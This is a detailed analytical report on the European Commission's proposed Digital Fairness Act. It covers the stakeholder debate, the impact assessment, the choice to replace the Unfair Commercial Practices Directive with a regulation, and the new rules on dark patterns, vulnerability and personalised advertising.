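Stakeholders then received more detailed questionnaires. According to the Digital Fairness Act Newsletter's *Commission Publishes DFA Consultation Summary Report*, these covered a possible duty of "fairness by design", which would require companies to assess their interfaces, recommendation systems and algorithms in advance. Other questions were whether the concepts of the average and the vulnerable consumer needed revision, and whether loot boxes needed transparency, parental tools or restrictions for minors.

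### The case for new rules

Consumer organisations and several groups of academics wanted binding legislation. BEUC had already argued that the newer digital laws leave too many traders covered only by the UCPD's general rules, and it called for an urgent update of consumer law. In 2026 it published a checklist for judging the future proposal. In a paper dated 20 July 2026, the European Consumer Centres Network (ECC-Net) used individual complaints from its casework to show where enforcement had failed, and asked for stronger and clearer rules.

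John Albert, Marijn Sax and Natali Helberger made a more structural argument in a DSA Observatory policy brief of May 2026. They regard manipulative and addictive designs as the predictable result of business models that depend on engagement, combined with the companies' advantage in power and information. If they are right, stopping one design at a time achieves little, because a company that earns more when people stay longer has a reason to invent another. Their argument supports a broad rule that covers future designs more strongly than it supports a long blacklist, which would miss new designs unless someone kept it up to date.

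### The case for waiting

Technology companies and their associations wanted the Commission to enforce existing law first. CCIA had taken this position the day after the Fitness Check appeared, and DIGITALEUROPE had criticised the evidence. On 16 March 2026 a group of European and international business associations wrote to McGrath and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, asking them to "pause and reset" the project. In the letter, which DIGITALEUROPE published, they objected to prescriptive design requirements, a longer blacklist, and the extension of duties modelled on the DSA to all online businesses. They argued that if companies were ignoring existing rules, new ones were unlikely to change that.

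They wanted the Commission to revise the CPC Regulation to improve cross-border enforcement, and finish a separate review of the EU's digital laws, before considering a DFA. In a submission that same month, Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram and depends on advertising, asked the EU to halt all new digital legislation, expressly including the DFA, until it had reviewed and reformed the existing laws.

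The associations also wrote that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board had found "the evidence base for the DFA" insufficiently robust. This misdescribes the Board's opinion, which dates from October 2024 and concerns the Fitness Check. The DFA was then only an assignment in a mission letter, so the Board could not have assessed the evidence for it. The Board's criticism is still relevant, because the Commission relied heavily on the Fitness Check to justify the proposal. But it concerned how harm and costs were measured, and the gaps in the law, such as the lack of a UCPD rule on how a free trial becomes a paid subscription, do not depend on those estimates.

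The argument for putting enforcement first also had a practical difficulty. The Commission wanted to investigate and fine traders itself in certain cross-border cases, and believed this required directly applicable rules. Revising the CPC Regulation alone could not have given it that power over practices covered by the UCPD while the UCPD remained a directive.

Some participants looked for a middle course. In February 2026, the think tank CERRE published *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, which discusses how to combine effective consumer protection with competitiveness and simpler regulation.

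### Governments between the two camps

Both the Commission and the business associations have quoted the Council's conclusions on the Consumer Agenda, dated 26 February 2026. The Commission cites the Council's recognition of "the need to address existing regulatory gaps" in support of the DFA. Three weeks after the conclusions were adopted, the business associations quoted a passage in which the Council asks that new initiatives serve simplification and "do not result in unnecessary administrative burden". Ministers wanted the Commission to close the gaps without adding unnecessary burden, which left open how much legislation they would accept.

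Other signals pointed towards restraint. The associations cited a letter on simplification that 20 member states, including France, Germany, Italy and Poland, had sent to the president of the European Council in October 2025. In a parliamentary debate on the consultation, Dóra Dávid of the centre-right European People's Party warned that adding rules where existing law already sufficed could hinder innovation and confuse consumers, according to the Digital Fairness Act Newsletter's *EU Parliament Debates Digital Fairness Act Consultation*.

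In Germany, two government-appointed bodies gave opposite advice. The Competition and Artificial Intelligence Commission, set up by the economics ministry, presented its final report at the end of April 2026 after six months of deliberation. It recommended a moratorium on EU digital legislation and advised the government not to support the DFA. The advisory council for consumer affairs (SVRV) replied on 16 June with *A Moratorium on EU Digital Legislation Is Not a Solution* (2026), which urged the government to support the DFA.

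Protecting children had broader support. The co-chairs of the Special Panel on child safety online called the DFA and the CPC revision a key opportunity to put children at the heart of consumer law. There was less agreement on how to establish a user's age. In February 2026 the French news site Électron Libre reported that the Commission was exploring large-scale age verification under the DFA, possibly through the EU's digital identity wallet. In the consultation, only 42% of those who wanted further general measures had supported mandatory age checks or age estimation in certain products, though 77% of research institutions had. The Commission eventually left the matter to the KIDS Act, its separate initiative on children's safety online.

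### The impact assessment

In an impact assessment, the Commission compares the options for a planned law and estimates their effects. The options under discussion for the DFA ranged from guidance and better enforcement, through greater user control and targeted prohibitions, to the general duty of fairness by design. The Commission would also use the results to choose between a directive and a regulation.

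The Commission estimated that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer harm a year, including the value of lost time, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Domínguez de Olazábal advises European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights organisations that had campaigned for stronger rules.

This is much more than the €7.9 billion the Commission estimated in 2024 for the total annual harm. No law can prevent more harm than there is, so the two estimates must measure different things. The earlier one covered only financial losses. Even if the measures eliminated all of those, the remaining €5.8 billion would have to come from something else, such as lost time. If it were all lost time, valued at €10 an hour, it would amount to 580 million hours a year, or about an hour and a quarter for each inhabitant of the EU. That is not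 implausible given how much time people spend on their phones, but the result depends on the value assigned to an hour and on how many of the hours spent scrolling count as lost.

Only part of the €13.7 billion reduction in harm can be credited to the DFA's new prohibitions. The Commission prepared the DFA together with the revision of the CPC Regulation, and some of the reduction would have to come from stronger enforcement, including of existing rules. The figure is also an upper estimate of what the measures could achieve, because it depends on traders complying or authorities making them comply.

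The Regulatory Scrutiny Board examines impact assessments as well as evaluations, and the Commission normally needs the Board's favourable opinion before going ahead with a proposal. The Board's doubts about the Fitness Check are a reason to be cautious about the new estimate wherever it relies on the same kind of survey answers.

### Where the proposal departs from the preferred option

At the end of an impact assessment the Commission names a preferred option, but the commissioners may adopt something else. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog compared the proposal with the preferred option the day after adoption and found that Article 12 left out a significant element, a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities.

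It prohibits advertising based on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal data, if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or if the trader uses data that EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive, such as data on health, religion or sexual orientation. Online platforms already covered by the DSA's equivalent rules are exempt.

A lender might infer from a man's browsing that he runs out of money before the end of each month, and show him advertisements for expensive short-term credit on the days when he has run out. Article 12 would not apply, because he is an adult and data on money troubles are not among the sensitive categories. An authority could still argue that the advertisements were an aggressive practice or breached the general clause, but it would have to prove this on the facts of the case.

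The omission is hard to explain from the preparatory work. Von der Leyen had singled out the exploitation of vulnerabilities in her mission letter, and the Commission repeated the point in its call for evidence. In the consultation, 85% of those who wanted EU action on personalisation supported restrictions on advertising that uses information about vulnerabilities, including 35 of 41 non-governmental organisations. Large companies and business associations mostly opposed the proposed measures on personalisation. Part of the reason for the omission may be that a vulnerability is hard to define, since almost any successful advertisement appeals to some wish or worry.

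The departure does not extend to the rest of the preferred option. According to the blog, for example, the impact assessment provided for deleting a special CRD rule on online interfaces for financial services, because the DFA's general ban on deceptive design would cover the same practices.

### The leaked draft and the adopted text

A draft reached the press two days before adoption. On 9 November, Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten manipulative online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) gave examples ranging from fake notifications to free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions. The same day, Seyfferth's *EU-Entwurf* (2026), an article for German web businesses, reported fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

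The proposal that the Commission adopted on 11 November contains both elements. A new part of the blacklist covers deceptive design, and Article 35 sets the 6% maximum. This higher maximum applies only to fines that the Commission itself imposes in large cross-border cases, so an ordinary web shop that read the German headline could easily have overestimated its risk.

The Commission announced the proposal under the title *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). Alongside this proposal, the Commission proposed a revised CPC Regulation and a directive simplifying consumer law.

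### Whose demands entered the text

The package included some demands from each camp. The percentages below are the shares of consultation respondents who wanted some EU action on the topic or, in the last row, who saw room for simplification.

| Demand | Who supported it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cover dark patterns outside online platforms | BEUC | Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface |
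| Make brands responsible for the influencers they use | At least 86% | Brands would have to ensure compliance, by contract or otherwise |
| Show the real-money price of items in games | At least 85% | Article 14 would require it where players pay with virtual currencies they have bought |
| Switch addictive features off by default for everyone | 58% | Consumers would have to be able to switch them off |
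| Restrict personalised pricing in general | 77% | Prohibited only towards minors and vulnerable consumers, where harm is reasonably likely |
| Revise the CPC Regulation before proposing a DFA | Business associations | The Commission proposed both together |
| Keep the blacklist as it is | Business associations | A new part on deceptive design |
| Reduce information duties for repeat purchases | 47% | A separate directive would amend the CRD to reduce traders' administrative burdens |

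On addictive design, the Commission chose an option close to the one offering consumers "more control", which 53% had supported. According to *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), the proposal would let consumers turn addictive features off, so an adult who does nothing would presumably still get autoplay. Having these features off by default would make a large difference in practice, because many people never open the settings menu.

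The rule on personalised pricing is also narrower than most respondents wanted. Only 49% had chosen a restriction limited to vulnerable consumers, including minors, while 77% wanted a general one. The rule would apply only if a trader knew with reasonable certainty that the customer belonged to a protected group, and traders would not have to collect more data to find out. Requiring them to do so would have given companies a reason to build even more detailed profiles of their customers, but the exemption makes it harder to hold a company responsible if it avoids learning about its customers' circumstances.

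Anne-Lise Sibony and three other legal scholars had argued for letting the Commission update the blacklist by delegated act, without having to ask Parliament and Council for a new law each time. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Commission adopted the idea only for digital practices. The Commission could therefore add a new unfair online practice to the list by delegated act, but Parliament and Council would still have to amend the law to add an equally unfair practice in doorstep selling.

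## Why the Commission chose a regulation

Parliament and Council could put nearly all of the DFA's new rules into a directive, as they did with the rules on fake reviews in 2019, so the content of the DFA did not determine its legal form. The Commission's call for evidence of July 2025 gave the likely form as "Directive or Regulation". By spring 2026 the Commission was considering a regulation. On 5 May 2026 a group of German associations objected in *Stellungnahme zur möglichen Umwandlung der UCP-Richtlinie in eine Verordnung* (2026), calling it neither necessary nor appropriate to convert the UCPD into a regulation.

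### Four possible forms

The Commission had four realistic options. The last column of the table assumes that Parliament and Council also give the Commission enforcement powers in the revised CPC Regulation.

| Option | New duties for traders | Transposition | What the Commission could enforce itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the 2021 guidance | None | None | Nothing |
| Amend the UCPD by another directive | Yes | In 27 states | Nothing |
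| Add a digital regulation and keep the UCPD | Yes | None for the new rules | The new rules only |
| Repeal the UCPD and replace it with a regulation | Yes | None | Old and new rules |

New guidance would have been the easiest option, since the Commission can issue it without the approval of Parliament or the Council. It would also have suited those who thought the law itself was sound. The *Digital Fairness Act Position paper* (2025) from Alliance Digitale, a French association of digital marketing companies, calls the UCPD "still fit for purpose" but inconsistently and often insufficiently enforced.

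However, guidance does not bind the courts. The Commission has said since 2021 that continuing to scroll is a transactional decision, but national rulings have still diverged. Guidance also cannot create missing rules, such as one on how a free trial may become a paid subscription. Urs Buscke of BEUC said in Computer Weekly's *EU law could usher in transformative change to digital ecosystems* that current EU law does not provide enough legal certainty about unfair practices online.

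An amending directive was the established method. When the Commission proposed the 2019 amendments, its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)185* (2018) explained in one sentence that a directive was the most appropriate instrument because the proposal amended four existing directives. National parliaments could insert the new provisions into their existing statutes. Negotiations in Brussels also tend to stay narrower, because an amending proposal opens only some of the articles to change.

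The disadvantage of a directive is that each country must then transpose it into national law. The EU adopted its latest amendments to the UCPD, on environmental claims and durability, in February 2024. The German government approved its bill to transpose them eighteen months later, on 3 September 2025. Schmidt-Kessel, a law professor who advised the Bundestag on the legislation, describes two parallel bills, each transposing parts of the UCPD amendments along with changes to the CRD. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, gave its opinion on both bills, and the government replied to both. A public hearing followed, for which Reppelmund (2025) submitted the joint comments of German business associations in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*. Every other member state had to go through some version of this process for the same twelve blacklist entries. Traders had to comply from September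 2026, about two and a half years after the EU adopted the directive. The DFA would apply twelve months after entering into force, although the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers that short for a law that requires companies to redesign their interfaces.

A separate digital regulation alongside the UCPD would have been a serious alternative. It would have left the rules for high-street shops unchanged, and the Commission could have enforced the new rules directly. It would also have been closer to what retailers wanted. EuroCommerce, Ecommerce Europe and Independent Retail Europe cite their own 2024 study, which found the existing framework largely adequate on dark patterns and recommended targeted adjustments over a major overhaul. They accuse the Commission of contradicting its earlier statements that it would take only targeted and limited measures.

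The boundary between the two laws would have caused difficulty. An invented stock figure on a shop's website is a misleading action under the UCPD and could also be a deceptive interface under a digital regulation. The Commission could have pursued the shop under the regulation but not under the UCPD, while national authorities applied both. Practices that involve no interface design, such as a salesman's false statement on the telephone, would have stayed entirely with the member states.

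The Commission chose to repeal the UCPD and replace it with a regulation. Busch, who teaches European business law in Osnabrück, called this ambitious because the Commission did more than add selected provisions to existing directives. His first impression was that the new rules fit well into the existing legal framework. The proposal would treat references to the UCPD in other EU laws as references to the new regulation.

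Choosing a regulation has two side effects. The name "Digital Fairness Act" is misleading, because the DFA would also cover offline trade, such as sales at a market stall. Sibony and colleagues consider "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation" a more accurate title. Also, because the proposal re-enacts the whole directive, Parliament and Council can reopen provisions that nobody had planned to change, including the general clause.

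### The two reasons in the explanatory memorandum

In the explanatory memorandum accompanying its proposal, the European Commission gives two reasons for choosing a regulation. First, one text would replace the 27 national regimes and leave less room for national courts and authorities to interpret the rules differently, which the Fitness Check had identified as the cause of much of the uncertainty in the market. Second, the Commission calls directly applicable rules a "legal precondition" for enforcing consumer law centrally in certain cases, which it proposes to do under the revised CPC Regulation.

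The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog treats harmonisation as the official rationale and enforcement as the more important one. The Commission does not rank them. But an amending directive could have achieved part of the harmonisation aim and none of the enforcement aim, so enforcement better explains why the Commission chose a regulation instead of another amending directive like those of 2019 and 2024.

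### Why the Commission could not fine a trader for breaching a directive

In recital 5 the Commission explains that it can enforce only provisions that are directly applicable. The reasoning behind this has several steps.

A trader can be fined only for breaching a duty. A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, so traders' duties come from the national laws that transpose it. A shop that misleads its customers in Milan breaches the Italian Consumer Code, while one that does so in Munich breaches the German Act against Unfair Competition (UWG).

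To fine the company for its conduct in both cities, the Commission would therefore have to establish a breach of both Italian and German law. Italian and German authorities and courts are responsible for applying those laws. The Commission applies EU law, and companies challenge its decisions before the EU courts, which mainly interpret EU law. In a case affecting the whole Union, the Commission would have to work through 27 national laws, each with its own case law, and might find a breach under only some of them.

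A regulation imposes the duty on companies directly under EU law, in the same words in every member state. The Commission can then make one decision about conduct in many countries, and the EU courts can review it. The Commission already does this in competition cases, where it fines companies under rules in the treaty, and under the DSA, which is also a regulation.

The Commission could not enforce the rules directly unless they were directly applicable, but direct applicability does not itself give the Commission that power. The power would come from the revised CPC Regulation, to which Article 30(4) of the DFA refers. According to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026), the Commission currently helps national authorities coordinate their actions but cannot enforce the rules directly.

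EU law might be able to authorise the Commission to apply national law, as it already does for the European Central Bank (ECB). The ECB supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and where the relevant EU rules are in directives, it applies the national laws that transpose them. Its power to impose fines is narrower. It can fine a bank itself for breaching directly applicable EU law, but if the bank has breached national law based on a directive, the ECB has to ask the national authority to open proceedings. "Legal precondition" may therefore be too strong a term for supervision or investigation, but the precedent supports the Commission on fines.

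### How much divergence a regulation would remove

The argument about 27 national regimes is less convincing, because the UCPD already fully harmonises its field. The Commission wrote in its 2018 memorandum that the directive had replaced divergent rules with "a uniform legal framework in all Member States". The German associations that objected in May 2026 argue that a regulation is not needed to achieve uniform law, because the UCPD already aims at it.

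How much a regulation would help depends on why the rules differ between countries. Some differences come from transposition. When 22 of the 27 member states missed the deadline for the 2019 amendments, traders faced old law in some countries and new law in others for up to two years. A regulation would prevent such delays.

A regulation would also make it easier to get rid of national rules that conflict with EU law. Belgium kept its ban on combined offers after transposing the UCPD, and the resulting lawsuits were between private parties. If the national rule in such a dispute is too clear to be read consistently with the directive, the directive alone generally does not oblige the court to disregard the rule. A regulation would oblige the court to do so, and a company could therefore rely on it against a competitor who invoked the stricter national rule.

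The best-documented differences have other causes. Germany requires a cancellation button for subscriptions and France requires renewal notices because the EU directives contain no express rules on these matters. New EU rules could close such gaps whether they took the form of a regulation or a directive. Courts, authorities and national guidelines have differed on how influencers must label advertising, although all were applying the same UCPD principle. The DFA would help here mainly by prescribing specific terms, "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", which a directive could also do.

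Concepts such as professional diligence would remain open to interpretation, and the existing exemptions for stricter national rules, for example on financial services and doorstep selling, would stay in place. Enforcement systems would still differ, except in cases that the Commission took over.

National authorities can still disagree about how to apply the law after a regulation replaces a directive, as they have in data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced a 1995 directive and has applied since 2018. In its draft decision on WhatsApp's privacy information, the Irish authority proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Authorities in other countries, applying the same regulation to the same facts, objected, and the board on which they all sit required the Irish authority to reassess the amount. It fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021.

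The Commission promises only to "reduce the scope" for divergence, and Sibony and colleagues write that a regulation "may" reduce it. The evidence does not support a much stronger claim, because the Commission has not measured what share of the differences comes from transposition, and the examples it relied on most in the Fitness Check come mainly from gaps in the law and differing interpretations.

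Some of the DFA's critics agree with the Commission that differences between member states are a problem. ACT, an association of app developers, counts "different implementation across Member States" among the main problems for small companies. Bitkom wants authorities to apply the existing rules uniformly across the EU. Neither concludes that the EU should add new rules, but a single text would ease the problem both describe.

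### Germany's unfair competition act

A more practical objection is that a regulation would fit less well with national law, for example in Germany. The UWG protects competitors and business customers as well as consumers, and its provision on misleading practices covers both consumers and businesses. Germany could fit the UCPD into this structure because a directive let it decide where to put each rule. The DFA would take the consumer rules out of the UWG. If a builders' merchant sent the same misleading leaflet to tradesmen and households, the DFA would apply to the leaflets sent to households and the UWG to those sent to tradesmen.

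Germany could not avoid this by copying the regulation into the UWG. The Court of Justice ruled in 1973 that member states may not reproduce a regulation in national law in a way that conceals its origin in EU law, because people might then not realise that the Court has the final say on how to interpret the regulation.

Germany would also have to restructure its blacklist, an annex to the UWG that the government has used for more than transposing the UCPD. According to Wettbewerbszentrale's *Stellungnahme Umsetzung Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2025), the government planned to transpose two provisions of the Consumer Credit Directive by adding new prohibitions to the annex as number 23d. If the DFA replaced the entries that come from the UCPD, prohibitions like these would have to stay in a much shorter national list or move elsewhere.

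The associations also worry about enforcement. In Germany, competitors and associations do most of the enforcement by asking the civil courts for injunctions. The Wettbewerbszentrale, a cross-industry association, is entitled to do so, according to its October 2025 position paper on the DFA. In a letter of 10 June 2026 to a federal minister, *Stellungnahme zu den Plänen der EU-KOM zur Umwandlung der UGP-Richtlinie* (2026), German associations defended the present system as legally certain and efficient to enforce. The UWG grants the right to an injunction for breaches of the UWG itself, so the German parliament would have to extend that right to breaches of the new regulation.

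This seems manageable, because German courts have long treated breaches of some EU regulations, such as the one on health claims for food, as unfair competition. In October 2024, in a case between two pharmacists about online sales of medicines, the Court of Justice confirmed that Germany may let competitors sue over breaches of the GDPR. The objection therefore does not show that private enforcement would have to end, but Germany would face considerable one-off work to revise a law that its courts and businesses know well, and some lasting untidiness. The Commission's claim to be simplifying the law also needs qualifying, because each of the 27 member states would have to repeal or rearrange its transposing legislation once.

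The German e-commerce association bevh also used the word "Systemwechsel" (change of system) in the headline of its press release, *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel* (2026), but its complaints are about the content of the rules. It objects to vague legal terms, to having to know whether an advertisement's target group includes vulnerable people, and to a ban on dark patterns that in its view would cover the permanent display of discounts, which is normal in physical shops. Traders would face the same difficulties if these rules were in a directive.

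### Legal basis, subsidiarity and proportionality

Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the usual legal basis for EU consumer law of this kind. The Commission relied on it, together with Article 169 on consumer protection, when it proposed to amend the UCPD in 2018. Article 114 allows the Parliament and the Council to adopt "measures" that bring national laws closer together for the sake of the internal market, and these measures can be regulations as well as directives. In 2010 the Court of Justice upheld a regulation with this legal basis that capped the price of mobile calls abroad.

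The EU can use the article only to remove real obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition. In 2000 the Court annulled a directive on tobacco advertising because differences between national laws are not enough to justify EU legislation. An obstacle is easy to show when an online shop needs a different cancellation page in each country. It is harder to show when a salesman visits pensioners in his own town, though the UCPD has covered such sales since 2007 too.

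Subsidiarity means that the EU may act only where member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves. In 2018 the Commission argued that online traders reach consumers across borders and that national authorities are poorly placed to deal with them alone. It added that new national legislation within the scope of the UCPD would conflict with the full harmonisation already in place. This second argument is somewhat circular, since one reason the states cannot act alone is that earlier EU law forbids it. But it does show that replacing the directive with a regulation takes less from national parliaments than it may seem to, because they have not been able to set their own level of protection in this field since 2007. They would lose the choice of how to word the rules and where to put them in national law. They could lose more on matters the EU has not yet regulated, such as subscription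 renewals.

Proportionality is the more relevant principle here because the EU treaty expressly applies it to the "content and form" of EU action. Under a 1997 protocol, the EU was supposed to prefer directives to regulations, other things being equal. The Lisbon Treaty dropped that preference in 2009. The institutions now choose the type of act case by case, but the choice must still be proportionate, so the Commission has to justify the form of its proposal as well as the content.

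The Commission's enforcement argument justifies a regulation for large cross-border cases, but the justification is weaker for domestic cases, which the Commission would never handle. A regulation confined to cross-border practices would interfere less, but a shop that sold only at home would then come under a different law once it accepted foreign orders. That would recreate the kind of fragmentation the Commission wants to remove.

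Business groups have used proportionality in a broader, political sense. In their March 2026 letter, the industry associations saw "clear contradictions" between the plans for the DFA and the EU's commitments to simplification and competitiveness. The three retail associations made a similar complaint about the finished proposal but accept a stronger role for the Commission in infringements across the Union, provided that its powers are clearly defined and proportionate. If that role includes fines, it requires directly applicable rules of some kind, so their position is compatible with a narrower regulation but not with merely amending the UCPD.

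### The directives that would remain directives

The Fitness Check covered three directives, and the Commission proposes to turn only one, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, into a regulation. The Unfair Contract Terms Directive would stay as it is. The CRD would remain a directive, with targeted amendments that the Commission has proposed in a separate directive.

Both of the Commission's reasons would also apply to the CRD. It too depends on 27 national transposing laws and fully harmonises most of its field, and the Commission cannot fine traders for breaching it. If a company operating across the EU made its subscriptions hard to cancel and also refused refunds to customers who withdrew within 14 days, the Commission could fine it under the DFA for the first practice. Enforcement against the second would stay with the member states, because the right to a refund comes from the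 CRD.

A likely explanation is that the CRD and the Unfair Contract Terms Directive affect contract law more than the UCPD does. They determine whether a customer may leave a contract or is bound by a term, and national civil codes govern the consequences. The UCPD mainly regulates how traders behave. Since the 2019 amendments, it has also required states to give consumers harmed by unfair practices remedies that include compensation and termination of the contract, but states may set the conditions for these remedies. The UCPD is therefore easier to separate from national law. The Unfair Contract Terms Directive also sets only a minimum standard, so converting it into a uniform regulation would require the EU to lower protection in the stricter countries or raise it elsewhere.

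The division is less clean in practice. The DFA contains rules on fairness in contracts, but only "to the extent that such practices qualify" as commercial practices. A trader who tells customers that they have no right to a refund misleads them about their legal rights, which the UCPD prohibits and the DFA would continue to prohibit. The Commission could therefore address some breaches of the CRD indirectly, by acting against the trader's misleading statements. It would be harder to act against a trader who described the right correctly but did not pay the refund.

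### A countdown timer in five countries

A Dutch online shop sells sofas in the Netherlands, Germany, France, Italy and Poland. A timer beside each discounted price counts down from fifteen minutes. When it reaches zero, it restarts, and the price never changes. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) mentions false urgency claims like this one among the dark patterns the Fitness Check found.

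Point 7 of the directive's blacklist also prohibits traders from falsely claiming that a product is available on particular terms only for a very limited time in order to force an immediate decision. Authorities do not have to prove that the claim affects the average consumer. Each of the five countries has its own version of point 7, for instance in the Dutch Civil Code, the French Consumer Code and the annex to the UWG. Because states could neither weaken nor extend the entry, the shop is breaking the law in all five.

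The procedures differ much more. In Germany a competitor or the Wettbewerbszentrale could ask a court for an injunction, while in Italy the competition authority could impose a fine. The timer affects at least three member states, so it could count as a "widespread infringement" under the current CPC Regulation. The five authorities could then coordinate their investigation and press the shop for a common commitment, but if the shop refused, each country would have to enforce its own law.

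Under the DFA, all five countries would apply the same entry in the same regulation. The shop could no longer argue that the Polish wording differed from the French, and a court in one country could draw more easily on a judgment from another. But each country would still follow its own procedure, and the result would probably be the same as today.

The Commission could not take over the case if the current thresholds continued to apply. Its new powers would cover only widespread infringements "with a Union dimension", which the Commission explained in 2018 as practices affecting at least two-thirds of the member states (18 countries) that together have at least two-thirds of the EU's population. The shop sells in five countries, which have about 59% of the population. If it expanded to 20 countries and passed both thresholds, the Commission could itself investigate the timer and fine the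 shop in a single decision. It could not do this while the prohibition was in a directive.

The legal form could also matter if the smaller shop let each discount expire at midnight and replaced it a minute later with one of the same size under another name. Each timer would be accurate, so point 7 might not apply, and the five countries' courts could disagree about whether the practice was misleading overall. If the EU added this practice to the blacklist by directive, the shop would have to stop in each country only when that country's new law took effect. Under the DFA, the Commission could add it by delegated act, and the ban would apply in all five countries from the same day.

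## What the new text keeps from the directive and what it adds

Most of the law that would apply to the Dutch sofa shop under the DFA already applies to it. The European Commission keeps the general clause, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices and the blacklist, but rewrites a few definitions. In its explanatory memorandum, it promises the same level of consumer protection as before. The main addition is Chapter III, on "digital fairness", which contains nearly twenty new and fairly specific obligations by the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's count.

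### The parts that carry over

The core provisions appear to keep their numbers, although the definitions move from Article 2 to Article 3. The general clause and the rule on vulnerable consumers stay in Article 5, the invitation to purchase in Article 7(4) and the exploitation of a personal misfortune in Article 9(c). Keeping the numbers is useful because two decades of judgments refer to these articles. When a new EU law re-enacts an older provision, the Court of Justice normally keeps its earlier interpretation if it considers the two versions equivalent. It did so after a regulation replaced the Brussels Convention, the treaty that determined which country's courts could hear a dispute.

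The new text also keeps the average-consumer standard. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) had called for a new definition of the average consumer, and for a duty of fairness by design as part of professional diligence. Some members of the European Parliament also doubt that the concept suits online markets. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) quotes the Danish Social Democrat Christel Schaldemose as saying that most people can be deceived online and that everyone is at risk. The Court already moved slightly in this direction in a 2024 case about an Italian lender that sold insurance alongside personal loans, when it accepted that the standard does not rule out the possibility that cognitive biases impair people's decisions.

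Member states could still set stricter rules in the four exempted areas, which include financial services and doorstep selling. An insurer selling across the EU would therefore have to keep checking each country's law, even though the basic rules would be in a regulation.

| Subject | Directive | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| General clause | Breach of professional diligence that materially distorts consumers' behaviour | Same substance |
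| Misleading and aggressive practices | Articles 6 to 9 | Same substance, with fewer details to disclose for traders who do not sell directly to consumers |
| Transactional decision | Buying, paying, keeping a product, using a contractual right | Also continuing to use a service |
| Causes of vulnerability | Mental or physical infirmity, age, credulity | Age, credulity and disability, plus serious misfortunes or circumstances |
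| Breach of the digital fairness rules | No such rules | Unfair in itself |
| Blacklist | 47 entries, which only Parliament and Council can change | Existing entries plus a part on deceptive design, which the Commission could extend |
| Stricter national rules | Allowed in four areas | Allowed in the same four areas |

In a small change to disclosure, Article 7(4) of the proposal would drop the requirement to state a geographical address in an invitation to purchase for traders who do not themselves sell to consumers. Under the directive, an influencer who recommends a face cream and gives its price may be making such an invitation, and if so, she must state her address. If she works from home, she has to tell her followers where she lives.

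### Continuing to use a service

Article 3(3) would settle the dispute over whether continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. Sibony and colleagues see this as consolidating how the UCPD has come to be interpreted. The Court of Justice extended the concept in 2013, in a case about an Italian supermarket that advertised a discounted laptop it did not have in stock. The court held that a customer's decision to enter the shop counts because it is directly connected with the decision to buy. That reasoning is harder to apply to someone scrolling through a free app with no purchase in mind.

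Suppose a free video app earns money from advertising. A viewer is about to close it when he sees a message that the next episode of his series starts in ten seconds. There is no next episode, only old clips, but he stays for half an hour, sees a dozen advertisements and buys nothing. Under the directive, the company could argue that he made no transactional decision, and it might win in some countries. Under Article 3(3), his decision to stay would be enough. The message was false, it concerned what the service offered, and it kept him watching, so an authority could treat it as a misleading action.

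The new definition of a transactional decision would help authorities much less against ordinary autoplay. A company that starts the next clip automatically has told the viewer nothing untrue. The authority would still have to show that autoplay is aggressive or contrary to professional diligence, and the definition does not help with either. This is one reason the Commission also proposed separate rules on addictive design.

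### A wider test of vulnerability

If a trader could foresee that a practice would affect only a group of especially vulnerable people, courts judge it by its effect on the average member of that group. Article 5(3) of the directive lists mental or physical infirmity, age and credulity as causes of vulnerability. The proposal replaces infirmity with disability and adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the added words come from the directive's rules on aggressive practices.

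An energy supplier might e-mail all its customers and urge them to "secure your supply" by accepting a new tariff before Friday. Customers who ignore the e-mail will not lose their electricity, and the supplier does not claim they will. Most compare prices or delete the e-mail, but a woman who is three months behind with her bills may read it as a threat of disconnection and accept a more expensive tariff.

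The e-mail is probably lawful if the court considers how the average customer would react. Under the directive, an authority that wanted the court to consider customers in arrears instead would have to argue that debt belongs on the list of three causes, which does not mention it. The Commission's 2021 guidance treats those causes only as examples, and a recital supports this reading by introducing them with "such as", but the guidance does not bind the courts. Under the proposal, serious debt could qualify as a circumstance that impairs judgement, and the court would then consider how the average customer in arrears would react. The supplier knows who is in arrears, so it would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the effect.

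The new wording still sets a fairly high threshold. An app may be able to detect that a user is bored, tired or lonely, but a court could easily decide that none of these is grave enough. Article 5(3) would therefore not go as far as Schaldemose's view that everyone is at risk online. The new wording could affect prices, however, because the proposed rule on personalised pricing also protects "vulnerable" consumers. If courts give the word the same meaning there, an airline that knew a customer was flying to a parent's funeral could not use his profile to charge him more if doing so was reasonably likely to harm him.

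### How Chapter III joins the old structure

Article 5(4) of the directive declares misleading and aggressive practices unfair. The proposal adds a point (c), under which any breach of Chapter III is also unfair. An authority that established such a breach would not also have to examine professional diligence or prove an effect on the average consumer, unless the Chapter III rule itself required it.

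Some of the act's rules take more judgement to apply than others. An influencer who left the required label off a paid post would breach Article 11 even if all her followers had guessed that it was an advertisement. Article 10, on deceptive design, requires more judgement because it prohibits interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour.

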